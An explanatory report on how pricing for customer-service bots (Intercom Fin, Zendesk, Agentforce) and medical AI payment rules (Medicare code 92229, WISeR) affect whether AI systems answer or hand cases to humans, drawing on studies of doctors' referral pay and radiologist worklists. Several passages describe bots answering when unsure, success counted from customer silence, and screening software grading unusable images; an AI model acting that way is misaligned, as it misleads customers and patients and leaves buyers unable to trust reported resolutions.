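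Fin's prices differ most in sales. When Fin screens potential customers, the business pays $9.99 for each one who meets its criteria and moves on to a next step, such as a sales call, and $0.99 for each one who doesn't. In a borderline case, a "yes" therefore earns Intercom ten times as much as a "no". But salespeople soon find out when a potential customer is unsuitable, so a wrong "yes" is easier to notice than a customer who leaves misinformed.

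### What other sellers charge

Zendesk, a rival of Intercom's, doesn't charge for a conversation just because the customer stops replying. Since 18 May 2026, it has sorted its bot's conversations into three tiers. An *assisted escalation* ends with a human employee and doesn't use up any of the business's paid allowance. If the customer instead asks for nothing more within 72 hours, a language model assesses whether the bot solved the problem. A conversation that passes is a *verified resolution*, which Zendesk charges for, and one that fails is a *contained resolution*, which is free. Zendesk charges businesses $1.50 per verified resolution if they commit in advance and $2 if they don't, according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its* (Tutova, 2026).

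In the example, Zendesk would earn $45 if all 30 silent customers passed the check and $30 if ten of them failed it. A good check therefore gives the seller less reason to let its bot guess, but the seller still earns nothing when the bot escalates a case.

The quality of the check matters a great deal, and Zendesk runs it itself. The company says a dedicated evaluation model, separate from the bot, confirms every resolution it charges for. But the model evaluates the text of the conversation, which may not show what happened afterwards. CX Today's *Zendesk Outlines Its Unique Pricing Strategy for AI Agents* recounts how Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, lost service while rebooking a flight through an airline's bot. He assumed the booking had gone through and learned otherwise only when he phoned the airline. An evaluation model might detect that the conversation broke off early.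 But if a bot had wrongly told him the booking was complete, the text alone would look like a success.

Zendesk's earlier rules relied more on silence to decide that a case was resolved. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* shows that one kind of automatic reply counted as a resolution after 72 hours without a response from the customer or an employee. Zendesk also counted a person's visits through different channels or devices as separate interactions, so if a customer got no help in a chat and then wrote by email, the chat could count as resolved and the email as a new case. In May 2024 a user complained on Zendesk's forum page *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that some conversations counted as resolved when the customer had "just left" and clearly hadn't got help.

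In November 2026 Zendesk introduced a plan called Unlimited, still in early access, which drops the fee per employee. It charges from $0.99 for each eligible issue resolved, "whether by AI, a human, or both", Tutova reports, and from $0.15 for a completed back-office task. Zendesk again decides which outcomes count. Under this plan, Zendesk earns the same when its bot hands an issue to an employee as when the bot answers, provided somebody solves the problem. A wrong answer could even cost Zendesk money if the check catches the mistake and no employee corrects it.

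Before it bought Fin, Salesforce sold its own customer-service AI, Agentforce, at $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added a price of $0.10 per action, such as updating a customer's record (Salesforce, 2025). Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists both kinds of price. Salesforce later began charging per resolution for a bot called Help Agent. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, notes that the announcement left some details open, including how Salesforce decides that a case is resolved.

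The next table applies these prices to the same 100 doubtful conversations, assuming that employees solve every case they receive, all 100 issues are eligible under Unlimited, and the price per conversation is the same however the conversation ends.

| Price | Seller's revenue if the bot answers | Seller's revenue if the bot hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, default escalation | $29.70 | $0 |
| Fin, procedure handoff | $29.70 | $99 |
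| Zendesk, $1.50 per verified resolution | Up to $45 | $0 |
| Zendesk Unlimited, $0.99 per resolved issue | $99 | $99 |
| Agentforce, $2 per conversation | $200 | $200 |
| Agentforce, $0.10 per action | $10 or more | Depends on the actions before the handover |

A seller that charges per conversation has no direct reason to prefer that its AI answer rather than escalate, but only because the business pays even when the AI fails. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, that buyers in 2023 were reluctant to pay for something that might not work. Charging only for resolutions reassured them, but it also meant that Intercom earned nothing from a conversation its AI escalated.

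Another weakness of charging per action is that the seller earns more when a bot takes five steps before giving up than when it gives up after the first. Futurum Group's *Will Zendesk’s Resolutions-Driven Strategy Resonate With Customers?* argues that charging for outcomes removes the suspicion that a seller is encouraging activity just to raise its fees. It adds that this works only if the contract clearly defines a resolved case, which is harder for complicated cases than for simple ones.

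### Do these prices keep customers away from staff?

Gladly's *The hidden cost of AI* (2025) argues that sellers who charge only for AI resolutions profit when customers can't reach an employee, and that unhelpful replies can count as resolutions. Gladly sells a competing product and charges for both resolutions and "assists", where the AI gives an employee the customer's history and suggests next steps. The article offers no data on how often rival bots keep customers from staff, but its argument about incentives is sound for default escalations, where answering earns $29.70 and handing over earns nothing.

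O'Reilly told Stripe that her whole company now works on raising resolution rates "because for us to win, our users have to win". This is true to the extent that a higher rate comes from better answers. But the users she means are the businesses that buy Fin, whose interests can differ from those of the people who write in.

Those businesses can protect themselves and their customers in several ways. They can write rules that send certain topics, or any customer who seems frustrated, straight to an employee without charge. They can also set a hard limit on spending, look up every conversation that Intercom charged for, and cancel if they don't like what they find.

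Looking up conversations is probably the most useful of these. A business with 10,000 resolutions a month pays Intercom $9,900. An employee can read a random 200 of them in ten hours, at three minutes each. If 20 of those customers left with a wrong answer or no real help, the share among all 10,000 is probably between 7% and 15%. The employee knows the shop's returns policy and can spot a wrong answer that the customer believed, which a billing rule based on silence can't do. Robylon (2026), another rival seller, recommends also comparing the number of billed resolutions with satisfaction scores and reopened cases.

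An audit like this helps only if the business acts on it, and a business that cares mainly about this month's staff costs may be content with a bot that rarely escalates. Paying the seller by subscription or per conversation instead wouldn't remove that motive.

A business loses sales if dissatisfied customers stop buying, so an online shop with many competitors has more reason to read the transcripts than a landlord whose tenants can't easily leave. The standard replies to the criticism are therefore fairly convincing where customers have a choice, but rather weak otherwise.

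### What the figures show

Sellers publish resolution rates more readily than any other figure. Fin's average was 67% in March 2026, according to Curran's post, and Dina reports a company figure of 76% in September. The rate would rise if the model improved, but also if the bot answered more often when unsure, because assumed resolutions count. Publishing confirmed and assumed resolutions separately would help distinguish these explanations, since the growth would be less impressive if nearly all of it came from customers who went silent.

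Comparing sellers is no more informative. Eggemeier told Tutova that AI resolves 80 to 90% of support interactions at Zendesk's most advanced customers. Gladly, which also charges for helping employees, reports 59% at the clothing company KÜHL. Gladly's criticism would predict a difference in this direction, but each seller chose its own examples and definition of a resolution. The businesses also receive different questions, and a shop that mostly gets questions about where a parcel is can automate more than one that mostly gets complaints.

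Repeat contacts would be better evidence, since a customer who asks about the same problem again within a week probably didn't get a good answer the first time. Zendesk itself warns that a team can close 500 cases in a day while many of those customers reopen them or contact support again. The complaint on its forum shows that people have disputed resolutions, but not how many or whether the price played a part. None of these figures isolates the effect of price.

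Intercom's own records could provide better evidence. On 12 March 2026, Intercom began charging $0.99 for each procedure handoff, which had been free, while prices stayed the same for businesses that used no procedures. Intercom could compare how handoffs and repeat contacts changed in the two groups after that date. It would still have to separate its own response from that of its buyers, because the charge gave Intercom a reason to encourage handoffs and buyers a reason to remove them from their procedures.

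## What happens under per-exam medical payment when the AI cannot give a result?

Intercom writes its own definition of a resolved case. A company that sells medical AI in the United States has less control, because the American Medical Association (AMA) defines the services that a clinic can bill for, and Medicare and other insurers decide what to pay for them. The clinic pays the software company under a separate contract. The AMA's definitions, the insurers' payment decisions and the contract all affect who earns money when the software returns "insufficient image quality" instead of a diagnosis.

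### How the money reaches the seller

American clinics bill insurers using five-digit procedure codes maintained by an American Medical Association panel. To set Medicare's payment for each code, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adds up "relative value units" for the doctor's work, the clinic's expenses and liability insurance. It multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor and adjusts the result for local costs.

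IDx-DR had no billing code of its own when it went on sale. In March 2019, the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *CPT code for New Technology IDx-DR* (2019) advised clinics to bill for ordinary retinal photography, code 92250, with the suffix "TC", which claims for the technical part of a service without a doctor's interpretation. In August 2020, CMS announced that it intended to cover code 92229, the first written specifically for AI (Parikh and Helmchen, *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, 2022). According to AAPC, an association of medical coders, this code covers retinal imaging to detect or monitor disease, with "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report".

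At first, the regional contractors that process Medicare claims set their own prices for the new code. Several chose $54.51, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio paid less. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code* warned that the lower price could slow patients' access there. In November 2021, CMS replaced these prices with the national rate of $45.36.

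The 2026 rate is $46.76, according to Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026). That is 1.4 value units at a conversion factor of $33.40. Blake reports in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (2026) that the factor falls to $32.63 in 2027. This would reduce the payment to about $45.68 if the exam keeps the same number of units, but that number may change because CMS is also removing some steps from the formula it uses to set rates.

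Private insurers often pay a percentage above Medicare's rate. Rates under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, vary by state. Alabama Medicaid's *New Coverage for procedure code 92229* (2025) sets a rate of $28.08, 40% below Medicare's. It allows one claim a year for each adult aged 22 or over who has diabetes and no diagnosed retinopathy.

The insurer's payment to the clinic and the clinic's payment to the seller influence each other. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR and now sells it as LumineticsCore, describes its customers as health care providers who need to recoup what they pay for the product. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) explains that CMS prices a clinic's direct expenses using AI suppliers' invoices, so what sellers charge clinics can affect what Medicare later pays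 those clinics.

For inpatients, hospitals can also bill Medicare for a temporary add-on payment for a new technology, on top of the fixed sum Medicare pays for a stay. The most Medicare would add for Viz LVO, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts the stroke team, was $1,040. Abràmoff and colleagues call the requirements an extremely high bar. The technology must be new and bring a substantial clinical improvement, and the hospital gets the add-on only if the stay cost more than the fixed sum. The add-on lasts at most three years and covers up to 65% of the cost. None of these terms depends on what the software concluded about the patient, so the add-on gives no direct reason to prefer an alert to no alert.

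CMS is still working out how to treat software. Its older expense categories cover staff time, supplies and equipment, and algorithms fit awkwardly into them (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). CMS asked for comments on the problem in July 2025. A year later it proposed a "Software as a Medical Service" framework for hospital outpatient care (Ropes & Gray, *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules*, 2026). It also proposed using the physician fee schedule, which already covers CPT code 92229, to pay for laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm.

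### Can a clinic bill for "insufficient quality"?

The wording of code 92229 doesn't settle whether a clinic can bill for an exam that ends without a diagnosis. The clinic has still taken photographs, and the software has analysed them and reported that they are too poor to use, which meets a literal reading of "analysis and report". But the code is for imaging that detects or monitors disease, and a report that a picture is blurred does neither. Digital Diagnostics itself paraphrases the service as ending in a "diagnostic report".

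The AMA gives subscribers detailed advice on its codes in CPT Assistant. In May 2026 that publication's *Coding Clarification* (2026) acknowledged ongoing questions about the retinal imaging codes and promised to address the use of modifiers, which are suffixes like the "TC" above. One modifier, 52, marks a service that the clinic provided only in part, so an insurer could pay for a failed exam in full, in part or not at all. A clinic in this position should check CPT Assistant first, and then ask its insurer.

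The table shows what each answer would mean for a clinic that examines 1,000 Medicare patients at the 2026 rate. It assumes that 39 of them get no result, the same share as in the IDx-DR trial, and that a partial payment is half the full one.

| Payment for a failed exam | Clinic's income | Lost to failed exams |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $46,760 | $0 |
| Half | $45,848 | $912 |
| None | $44,936 | $1,824 |

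If insurers pay in full for exams that give no result, the clinic has no financial reason to want software that guesses, but it also has little financial reason to work for a usable picture. About 35% of the patients in the trial did not complete the photography at the first attempt. A clinic that gave up after that attempt could bill Medicare $16,366 for 350 exams without a result. Few clinics would do this, since they also want to help their patients, but a busy one might skip the drops that widen the pupil.

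If insurers pay nothing when the AI gives no result, the clinic has a reason to retake the picture, use the drops, improve the lighting and buy software that returns more results. AEYE Health claims a success rate above 99% in *How CPT 92229 turns DR screening into a revenue line*. A rate of 99% would mean 29 more results per 1,000 patients than in the IDx-DR trial, worth $1,356 to the clinic. A seller can achieve a high rate with a better camera and clearer instructions, or by accepting worse pictures, and the clinic can't tell which from the rate alone. The advertisement is no evidence that AEYE Health accepts worse pictures.

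A clinic could also send the failed photographs to a doctor elsewhere. Medicare pays $30.39 for this remote reading under another code, 92228, but a clinic generally can't bill for both services on the same day. If failed exams were paid in full, the clinic would earn $46.76 by stopping at "insufficient quality" and nothing extra for asking the doctor. If failed exams earned nothing, the clinic would earn $30.39, less the doctor's fee, by asking the doctor. Paying in full when the AI abstains could therefore discourage clinics from deferring to a doctor.

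Alabama limits how often a patient can have the exam, so a clinic that billed for a failed exam couldn't bill for a better attempt a month later. It would do better to bring the patient back before filing the claim. A second attempt helps the patient, but the clinic gets no payment if they don't return. Code 92229 also pays the same for one eye as for two, so a clinic that gets a result for one eye may have no financial reason to keep trying with the other.

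#### The seller's contract

The seller's loss from a failed exam depends on its contract with the clinic, which outsiders rarely see. If the clinic pays a subscription or a fee for every exam it runs, the seller loses no immediate revenue when an exam fails. If the clinic pays only for results, at $25 each for example, 39 failed exams cost the seller $975.

Liability counters the incentive to give a result. Abràmoff and colleagues note that AMA policy requires the makers of autonomous AI to accept liability for its performance. If the software had cleared all 33 patients in the trial who got no result, it would have been wrong about the ten who needed a specialist, or 30% of the time. At $25 a result, clearing such patients would be unprofitable if each missed case cost the seller more than about $83 on average. One successful claim of $100,000 for every 1,000 missed cases would bring the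 average to $100. So for this group of patients, even a fairly small chance of a lawsuit might outweigh the fee.

### How often do these systems give no result?

The answer varies widely between systems. The table compares four studies, though they count different things, and human graders have their own standards for what is usable.

| Study | AI gave no result | Human graders called unusable |
|---|---|---|
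| IDx-DR trial, United States | 33 of 852 patients | – |
| Google, Thailand | About a fifth of images | – |
| Community health centre, India | 4 of 686 eyes | 50 of 686 eyes |
| Mobile clinics, Dominica | None | Both eyes in 52 of 587 patients |

Google's system in Thailand shows how strict image standards can burden patients. For a study published in 2020, Beede and colleagues observed nurses using it in ordinary clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected about 21% of the clinics' 1,838 images, many of them taken in poor light. A rejection could mean the patient had to travel to a specialist.

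The Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It first compared three commercial systems on 500 eyes. Two graded every eye, but one of these reported retinopathy in 446 eyes, while the human grader found it in 133. The third declined to grade 6.2% of the eyes and reported retinopathy in 122. A buyer who looked only at the share of eyes graded would have ranked the system that reported 446 cases joint first, despite its hundreds of false alarms.

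The researchers chose the most accurate of the three, which was the other one that had graded everything. After its maker trained it further, they installed it at a community health centre in Punjab, where it accepted 682 of 686 eyes. The graders considered 50 of the eyes unusable, but the software rejected only four of those and graded the other 46, so its specificity for usable images was 8%.

Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens, and the software accepted all 21. Software might be able to read some pictures that people can't, but "no result" followed by a referral would have been useful here, because a retake doesn't help much with a cataract and the patient needs an eye doctor anyway. The researchers suspect that cataracts also caused false alarms.

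Clinics can prevent many failures. Uncontrolled lighting and power problems initially left 26% of images at the Indian sites unusable. With darkrooms, better equipment and other changes, 95.6% of images were gradable. If insurers paid nothing for failed exams, clinics would have a stronger reason to make such improvements, but poor clinics might not have the money.

A referral also helps only if the patient goes. The Indian programme referred 64 people, and the researchers confirmed that nine went for a review, five of them to places without eye care. The harvest was the most common reason for not going. When few patients reach a specialist, a referral is worth less, so by the formula for q* the system should accept somewhat less certain results. Taking another picture during the same visit also becomes more valuable.

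In Dominica, the researchers ran the software, which grades every picture, only after the clinics had finished, so its usual prompt to retake a poor picture was not used. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* gives results with and without the 52 patients whose images the grader found unusable in both eyes. Comparing the two sets shows that the software classified 20 of these patients as not needing referral. The programme's rule was to refer all 52, since a cloudy picture can itself be a sign of eye disease. The 20 were a third of all the patients whom the grader referred and the software did not. The retake prompt would probably have reduced that number in normal use.

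None of these studies varied what anyone was paid. Abstention rates ranged from zero to one image in five, which shows that makers have a lot of freedom in setting the quality threshold, but not that money influenced their choices. The Thai and Dominican systems could equally well differ because their makers disagreed about whether a doubtful grade is better than none.

### What can a guess miss?

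Someone has to examine ungradable patients again later to find out whether they have eye disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012) used national records of such follow-up from a programme where people, not AI, graded the photographs. When a photograph was unusable, the programme offered an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope with a bright light. The central database often lacked the result of that examination, so 3,567 newly diagnosed patients had an ungradable first photograph and no other result.

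At their next screening, 2,198 of these patients (61.6%) had no retinopathy, 356 (10.0%) had some, and 1,013 (28.4%) still had ungradable pictures. Assuming that the disease was already there at the first visit, a system that guessed "healthy" for all 3,567 would have been wrong about at least 356 of them. If everyone with a second ungradable picture also had retinopathy, it would have been wrong about 1,369 (38%).

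Most of these mistakes were probably minor. Among all the Scottish patients with a usable picture, only one in ten cases of retinopathy was serious enough for a referral. If the same was true of the 356, about 36 needed a specialist, or 1.4% of the patients who got a result the second time. That is below the 4% limit in the earlier screening example, where a missed disease cost $1,000 and a handover $40. Taking another photograph might therefore have been a better use of money than sending all these patients straight to a specialist.

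In the American trial, about 30% of patients without a result had serious disease. The Scottish patients had just been diagnosed with diabetes, so they'd had less time to develop eye damage. The right response to a bad picture therefore depends on the patient, but code 92229 pays the same for both groups.

The 1,013 patients with two bad pictures are harder to judge. Patients with ungradable pictures were 72 years old on average, about ten years older than newly diagnosed patients overall, and many may have had cataracts. A guess of "no retinopathy" could be right for such a patient and still delay treatment for another condition.

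### The case for paying per exam, and the risk of overuse

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that insurers should pay for medical AI per patient. Michael Abràmoff created IDx-DR, one such system, and he and one of his six coauthors disclose a financial interest. They compare several ways to set the price. A price that covers only the cost of one more exam would be very low and wouldn't recover what the company spent on research and testing. Selling the system outright for its full cost would leave poorer clinics without it. A price based on what a human specialist charges would probably save nothing.

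They prefer what they call the access-maximizing value. Suppose n patients need an exam, a share c of them get one, and each exam costs v. Insurers then spend ncv. If AI can examine all n patients for the same total, the price per patient is

cv.

For example, if a specialist's exam costs $100 and half of patients get one, insurers could pay $50 per AI exam and cover every patient without spending more. According to Parikh and Helmchen, 30 to 60% of Medicare patients with diabetes get screened, which would give a price between $30 and $60. Medicare's actual rate falls within that range, although the $100 is only an illustration.

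The calculation assumes that the AI can serve every patient. It is easy to extend to a system that fails on a share u of patients, who then need the specialist's exam at the full price. If insurers pay for failed AI exams too, staying within the same total requires a price of

(c − u)v.

The price in the example falls from $50 to $46.10 when u is 3.9%, and to $29 when u is 21%. An insurer that ignores failures therefore pays too much for a system that often abstains. But if it lowered the price for each product's abstentions without also checking for errors, it would reward a product that graded every picture, even those of very poor quality.

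Parikh and Helmchen worry that payment per use leads to overuse. Each additional run of the software costs little, and it can happen automatically, without a clinician deciding that a particular patient needs it. In their account, overuse becomes likely when the payment exceeds the combined value of the benefit to the patient and the time saved for the clinician. The cost of running software also tends to fall, so a rate that was fair at first becomes too generous unless insurers keep revising it. They mention that CMS has acknowledged that AI carries a greater risk of overuse than most devices.

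Their evidence comes from other technology and includes research linking lower fees to fewer unnecessary scans. They say it may take years to find out whether the same happens with AI. They also accept that paying too little could hold back useful systems, and suggest alternatives such as paying for outcomes.

For eye screening, the worry seems weaker to the extent that the main problem is too few exams. Digital Diagnostics reports that clinics hesitated to invest before there was a national rate. Each exam also requires a patient to sit for pictures and staff to take them, and insurers such as Alabama Medicaid pay for only one a year. Abràmoff and colleagues' method also partly addresses the worry, because it caps total spending on the exams even if everyone has one. But it leaves out the treatment and further visits that follow, which could account for much of the extra spending.

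The argument is stronger for software that can run on scans a hospital already has. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Here's the AI White Paper on Paying for AI* (2026), an essay written with ChatGPT, summarises reporting by the news site STAT on software that looks for signs of heart disease in chest scans made for other reasons. At its figures of roughly $15 a scan and 19 million scans a year, running the software on every scan would cost about $285 million a year, not counting any follow-up tests.

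Overuse of exams and poor abstention by the AI are separate problems, and fixing one can worsen the other. If insurers pay for failed exams, a clinic can profit from photographing patients whose cataracts make a result unlikely. Refusing to pay for failed exams removes that profit, but the AI's seller then gains more by having it grade poor pictures.

### When Medicare pays for a "no"

Under code 92229, the clinic earns the same whether or not the software finds disease. By contrast, Medicare's WISeR programme pays its contractors a share of the spending they prevent by denying treatment requests, and nothing for approving them.

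Suppose a treatment costs $2,000 and the contractor's share is 10%, so a denial earns $200. The contractor thinks the request has a 60% chance of being valid. If a quarter of wrong denials are overturned on appeal and CMS then takes the money back, a denial still earns $170 on average. Like the refunds in the small model, this repayment makes wrong denials less profitable but never makes an approval pay better than a denial.

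The compulsory review by a clinician makes a denial less profitable to pursue, because the clinician must be paid and may disagree. If a review costs $50, the contractor gains from sending a request to the clinician only if the chance of a denial that survives appeal is at least 25%. Otherwise, it saves money by approving the request at once.

This gives the contractor, unlike an eye clinic paid per exam, a financial reason to pass doubtful requests to a human. But the contractor earns its $200 only if that human also says no.

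## How does the pay of the humans involved affect deferral?

Clinicians review WISeR denials, and eye specialists, radiologists and support staff take over cases from AI systems. How these people are paid can affect which cases they pick up first and how carefully they check an AI's suggestion. Human experts also hand over cases of their own, and economists have studied for decades how pay affects that choice.

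### Referrals by general practitioners

In many countries, patients need a referral from a general practitioner (GP) to see a specialist. Under capitation, the GP receives the same sum whether or not they refer the patient, and referring saves them time. Under fee-for-service, a GP who refers someone they could have treated gives up a fee. If pay influences the decision, GPs should refer less under fee-for-service.

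Until October 1987, GPs in the city of Copenhagen earned most of their income from capitation, while those in the surrounding county earned about half of theirs from fees. The city then adopted the county's system. *Changing remuneration systems* (Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues, 1990) compared what city GPs did in one week before the change with what they did in one week in March 1988 and another in November 1988, using the county's GPs as a control group.

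With rates before the change set at 100, the city GPs' diagnostic services that now earned a fee rose to 160 by November 1988, and their treatments to 195. In the county, they rose only to 108 and 115. Meanwhile, the city GPs' referrals fell to 77 for referrals to specialists and 68 for referrals to hospitals.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 130 of the city's 265 GPs agreed to take part, and the researchers had complete records from 71, who may not have been typical. One week of referrals from 71 GPs is also a small sample, so the figure for hospital referrals could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 85. In March 1988, neither fall was large enough to rule out chance.

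Fees increased some services much more than others. Flierman and Groenewegen, in *Introducing fees for services with professional uncertainty*, expected the largest increases where doctors agreed least about when a service was needed, and the data fitted this expectation. They measured agreement by how well patients' diagnoses predicted the use of each service, but they did so after the fees began, so the fees may have caused some of the disagreement. If they are right, pay has the most influence on doubtful cases, which are also the cases where an AI system's threshold determines whether it defers.

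Norway tried a change in the opposite direction. From 1993 to 1996, four municipalities tested a system with patient lists and capitation (Godager, *Allmennlegetjenestene*, 2026). Capitation replaced a fixed practice allowance, and fees became a smaller part of GPs' income. Iversen and Lurås (*The effect of capitation on GPs' referral decisions*, 2000) predicted that these GPs would refer more patients, and found support for this in a sample of participating GPs. They called the study exploratory. Because capitation and fees changed together, it is also hard to say which mattered more.

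A later Norwegian study is more convincing because it compared the same doctors under both kinds of pay. Brekke, Holmås and colleagues (2018), in *How does the type of remuneration affect physician behaviour?*, identified 471 locums (doctors who fill in for absent GPs) who had worked both on a fixed salary and on fee-for-service. The practice they covered determined how they were paid, so the comparison largely avoids the problem that doctors who care more about money may choose fee-for-service. On fee-for-service, the locums referred over 15% fewer patients to hospital for planned care. The effects came largely from those who later took permanent fee-for-service posts, and who presumably cared more about money.

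Fewer referrals did not seem to harm patients. Under fee-for-service, a patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a week of seeing the doctor was almost 19% lower than when doctors were on a salary. The doctors also ran more tests, performed more procedures and called patients back more often, so they may have treated problems that they would otherwise have referred or missed. The researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age, income and diagnosis, but other differences between the practices may explain part of the result.

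Estimates of how much doctors' pay affects referrals vary widely in Ontario, Canada. Western University (2018) reports that family doctors who switched from mostly fees to mostly capitation increased their referrals by more than 5%. *What is the impact of primary care model type on specialist referral rates?* (Liddy, Singh and colleagues, 2014) found a similar gap of 3 to 6% between doctors on the two systems. But *Association between primary care physicians’ practice models and referral rates to specialists* (Rahman, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,301 doctors and found that those paid only by fees referred 28 to 29% less often than doctors in teams with nurses and other staff.

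Having a team doesn't explain that gap, because doctors on capitation without a team referred about as often as those with one. But doctors choose their payment system, and those who prefer pure fee-for-service may differ in other ways, so the 5% figure from doctors who switched systems probably better reflects the effect of pay alone.

#### Are fewer referrals better or worse?

Godager warns against judging doctors by how often they refer, because the rate combines two kinds of decision. If a share p of patients need a specialist, the referral rate is

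p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Here sensitivity is the share of patients needing a specialist whom the GP refers, and specificity is the share of other patients whom the GP keeps. Suppose that 100 of a GP's 1,000 patients need a specialist, and the GP refers 80 of them along with 90 who don't. A new fee then cuts referrals from 170 to 140. If the GP has stopped making 30 unnecessary referrals, specificity has risen and everyone gains. If the GP has instead kept 30 patients who needed a specialist, sensitivity has fallen and the fee has done serious harm. The referral rate is the same in both cases. A buyer who sees only an AI system's deferral rate likewise can't tell whether a drop came from fewer unnecessary deferrals or fewer necessary ones.

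Cochrane's 2021 review, *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings*, covers 27 studies. It concludes that higher fees probably increase the quantity of care, but that the effects of payment on patients' health are uncertain.

### What carries over to a seller of software

Laboratory experiments can control what every patient needs, which is rarely possible in a clinic. In a 2011 experiment by Dulleck et al., 936 people played buyers and sellers of a credence good. In theory, either liability for inadequate treatment or letting buyers verify what they received should have been enough for the market to work well, but liability made a large difference and verifiability made little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often provided inadequate treatment.

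This suggests that, for AI, making a seller liable for wrong answers will do more than letting customers see whether a human has taken over. However, the participants were playing a game for money and had no professional reputation or patients to consider.

The GP studies suggest that a seller paid only for answers will hand over fewer cases, but they are a poor guide to how many fewer. A busy GP who refers a patient can fill the time with another paying patient. Software isn't short of time in this way, so each handover is a lost sale. The Copenhagen GPs' total contacts with patients rose at first but returned to about the county's level within a year, and Krasnik and colleagues suggest that doctors aim for a target income rather than the highest possible one. A company with investors is less likely to stop at a target.

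The benefit to Norwegian patients is even less certain to carry over. A GP who keeps a doubtful case can run a test or see the patient again next week, and fee-for-service pays for both. A bot that answers a doubtful question for $0.99 may do nothing extra. The closest equivalent would be a bot that spends more effort on the question before answering. As the small model showed, whether that is profitable depends on the price.

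### When AI takes the easy cases

A system that defers only when it is unsure leaves people with a harder mix of cases. If they earn a flat fee per case, their hourly pay falls. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans at $10 each. Eighty are easy and take two minutes each, while 20 are hard and take eight minutes each. An AI then takes over some or all of the easy ones.

| Easy scans the AI takes | Scans left | Reading time | Radiologist's income | Pay per hour |
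|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 320 minutes | $1,000 | $187.50 |
| 60 | 40 | 200 minutes | $400 | $120 |
| All 80 | 20 | 160 minutes | $200 | $75 |

An AI that reads 60 of 100 scans saves only 37.5% of the radiologist's reading time. To keep the radiologist's hourly pay the same, the buyer would have to raise the fee to about $15.60 a scan, or $625 for the remaining 40. The AI then saves the buyer money only if it costs less than $6.25 a scan. A buyer who compared the AI's price with the old $10 fee might think $9 a good price, and end up spending $1,165 instead of $1,000.

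Something similar has already happened without AI. Doctors who aren't radiologists now read more of the blood vessel ultrasounds, and AuntMinnie's *Are nonradiologists cherry-picking imaging studies?* reports that this is increasing the number of complex cases radiologists read.

#### Choosing cases by fee

If the fee doesn't rise for deferred cases, radiologists have a reason to avoid them. In the example, radiologists earn $300 an hour on easy scans and $75 on hard ones. American radiologists' pay often depends on relative value units, which don't always match the work involved.

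Researchers at West Virginia University studied how radiologists choose scans from a shared list on a platform. Their data covered more than 2.1 million exams from 2014 to 2017, according to Radiology Business. AuntMinnie reported in *Teleradiology workflow protocols may delay healthcare* that the radiologists' choices were related to both a scan's priority and how well it paid for the work involved.

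*As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (West Virginia University, 2023) reports that delays were most common among "expedited" scans, such as those for patients who can't leave hospital without a result. It adds that radiologists were not necessarily neglecting medically urgent scans. A case deferred by an AI could easily wait in the same way if it takes more work than its fee reflects, though the study wasn't about AI.

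One remedy for cherry-picking is to credit radiologists for the minutes a scan should take. Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists* describes a radiology group that does this, using AI to estimate how complex each case is. Another remedy is to assign scans instead of letting radiologists choose them. The RSNA Daily Bulletin (2021) reports that when an academic department partly automated its assignments, hourly output rose for the four radiologists who had the lowest and fell for the four who had the highest. This suggests that some of the earlier gap came from which scans each radiologist picked, although a trial in one department can't establish this.

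#### Doctors' easy visits

Sharif Vakili, a physician at Stanford, and his co-authors argue in the March 2026 issue of *NEJM Catalyst* that a doctor who prescribes an AI tool that provides care directly may lose the fees for that care. In HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026), Vakili says such a tool "takes away your easy visits". A doctor who bills by time would also lose income if AI shortened a visit from 30 minutes to 15. Vakili and his co-authors propose paying doctors to manage the care that AI provides, at a rate based on its complexity.

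They are arguing from incentives, and a doctor with a long waiting list could fill the time saved with other patients. But their argument also implies that a busy doctor on a flat fee who could choose the tool's settings would earn the most by having it defer the quick visits to the doctor and handle the long ones itself. If the long visits are also the doubtful ones, patients need the tool to defer those instead.

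### Who pays for more deferrals?

A small change in coverage can mean a large change in human work. Suppose an AI system receives 1,000 customer queries a day and defers 5% of them. If it defers 15% instead, its workload falls by about a tenth, from 950 queries to 850, but the number sent to the buyer's staff triples from 50 to 150. At ten minutes per query, the staff's work rises from about eight hours a day to 25, and at $30 an hour the daily cost rises from $250 to $750.

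Under a subscription, a seller that spends 10 cents producing each answer saves $10 a day from this change, while the buyer spends $500 more on staff. If the seller charges $1 per answer instead, it loses $100 a day in sales, and the buyer's extra cost is only $400 because it pays $100 less in fees.

The extra work may still be worthwhile. If 30 of the 100 newly deferred queries would have received a wrong answer, and each wrong answer costs the customer $20, staff who get them all right prevent $600 of harm for $500. But the buyer pays for the work and customers get most of the benefit, so the buyer may ask the seller to lower the threshold.

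Tripling the deferrals doesn't always triple the work. A system that raises its threshold also defers queries it was somewhat more confident about, and people may find these easier too. If the 100 extra queries take six minutes each, the staff's work rises to about 18 hours, or 2.2 times the original amount.

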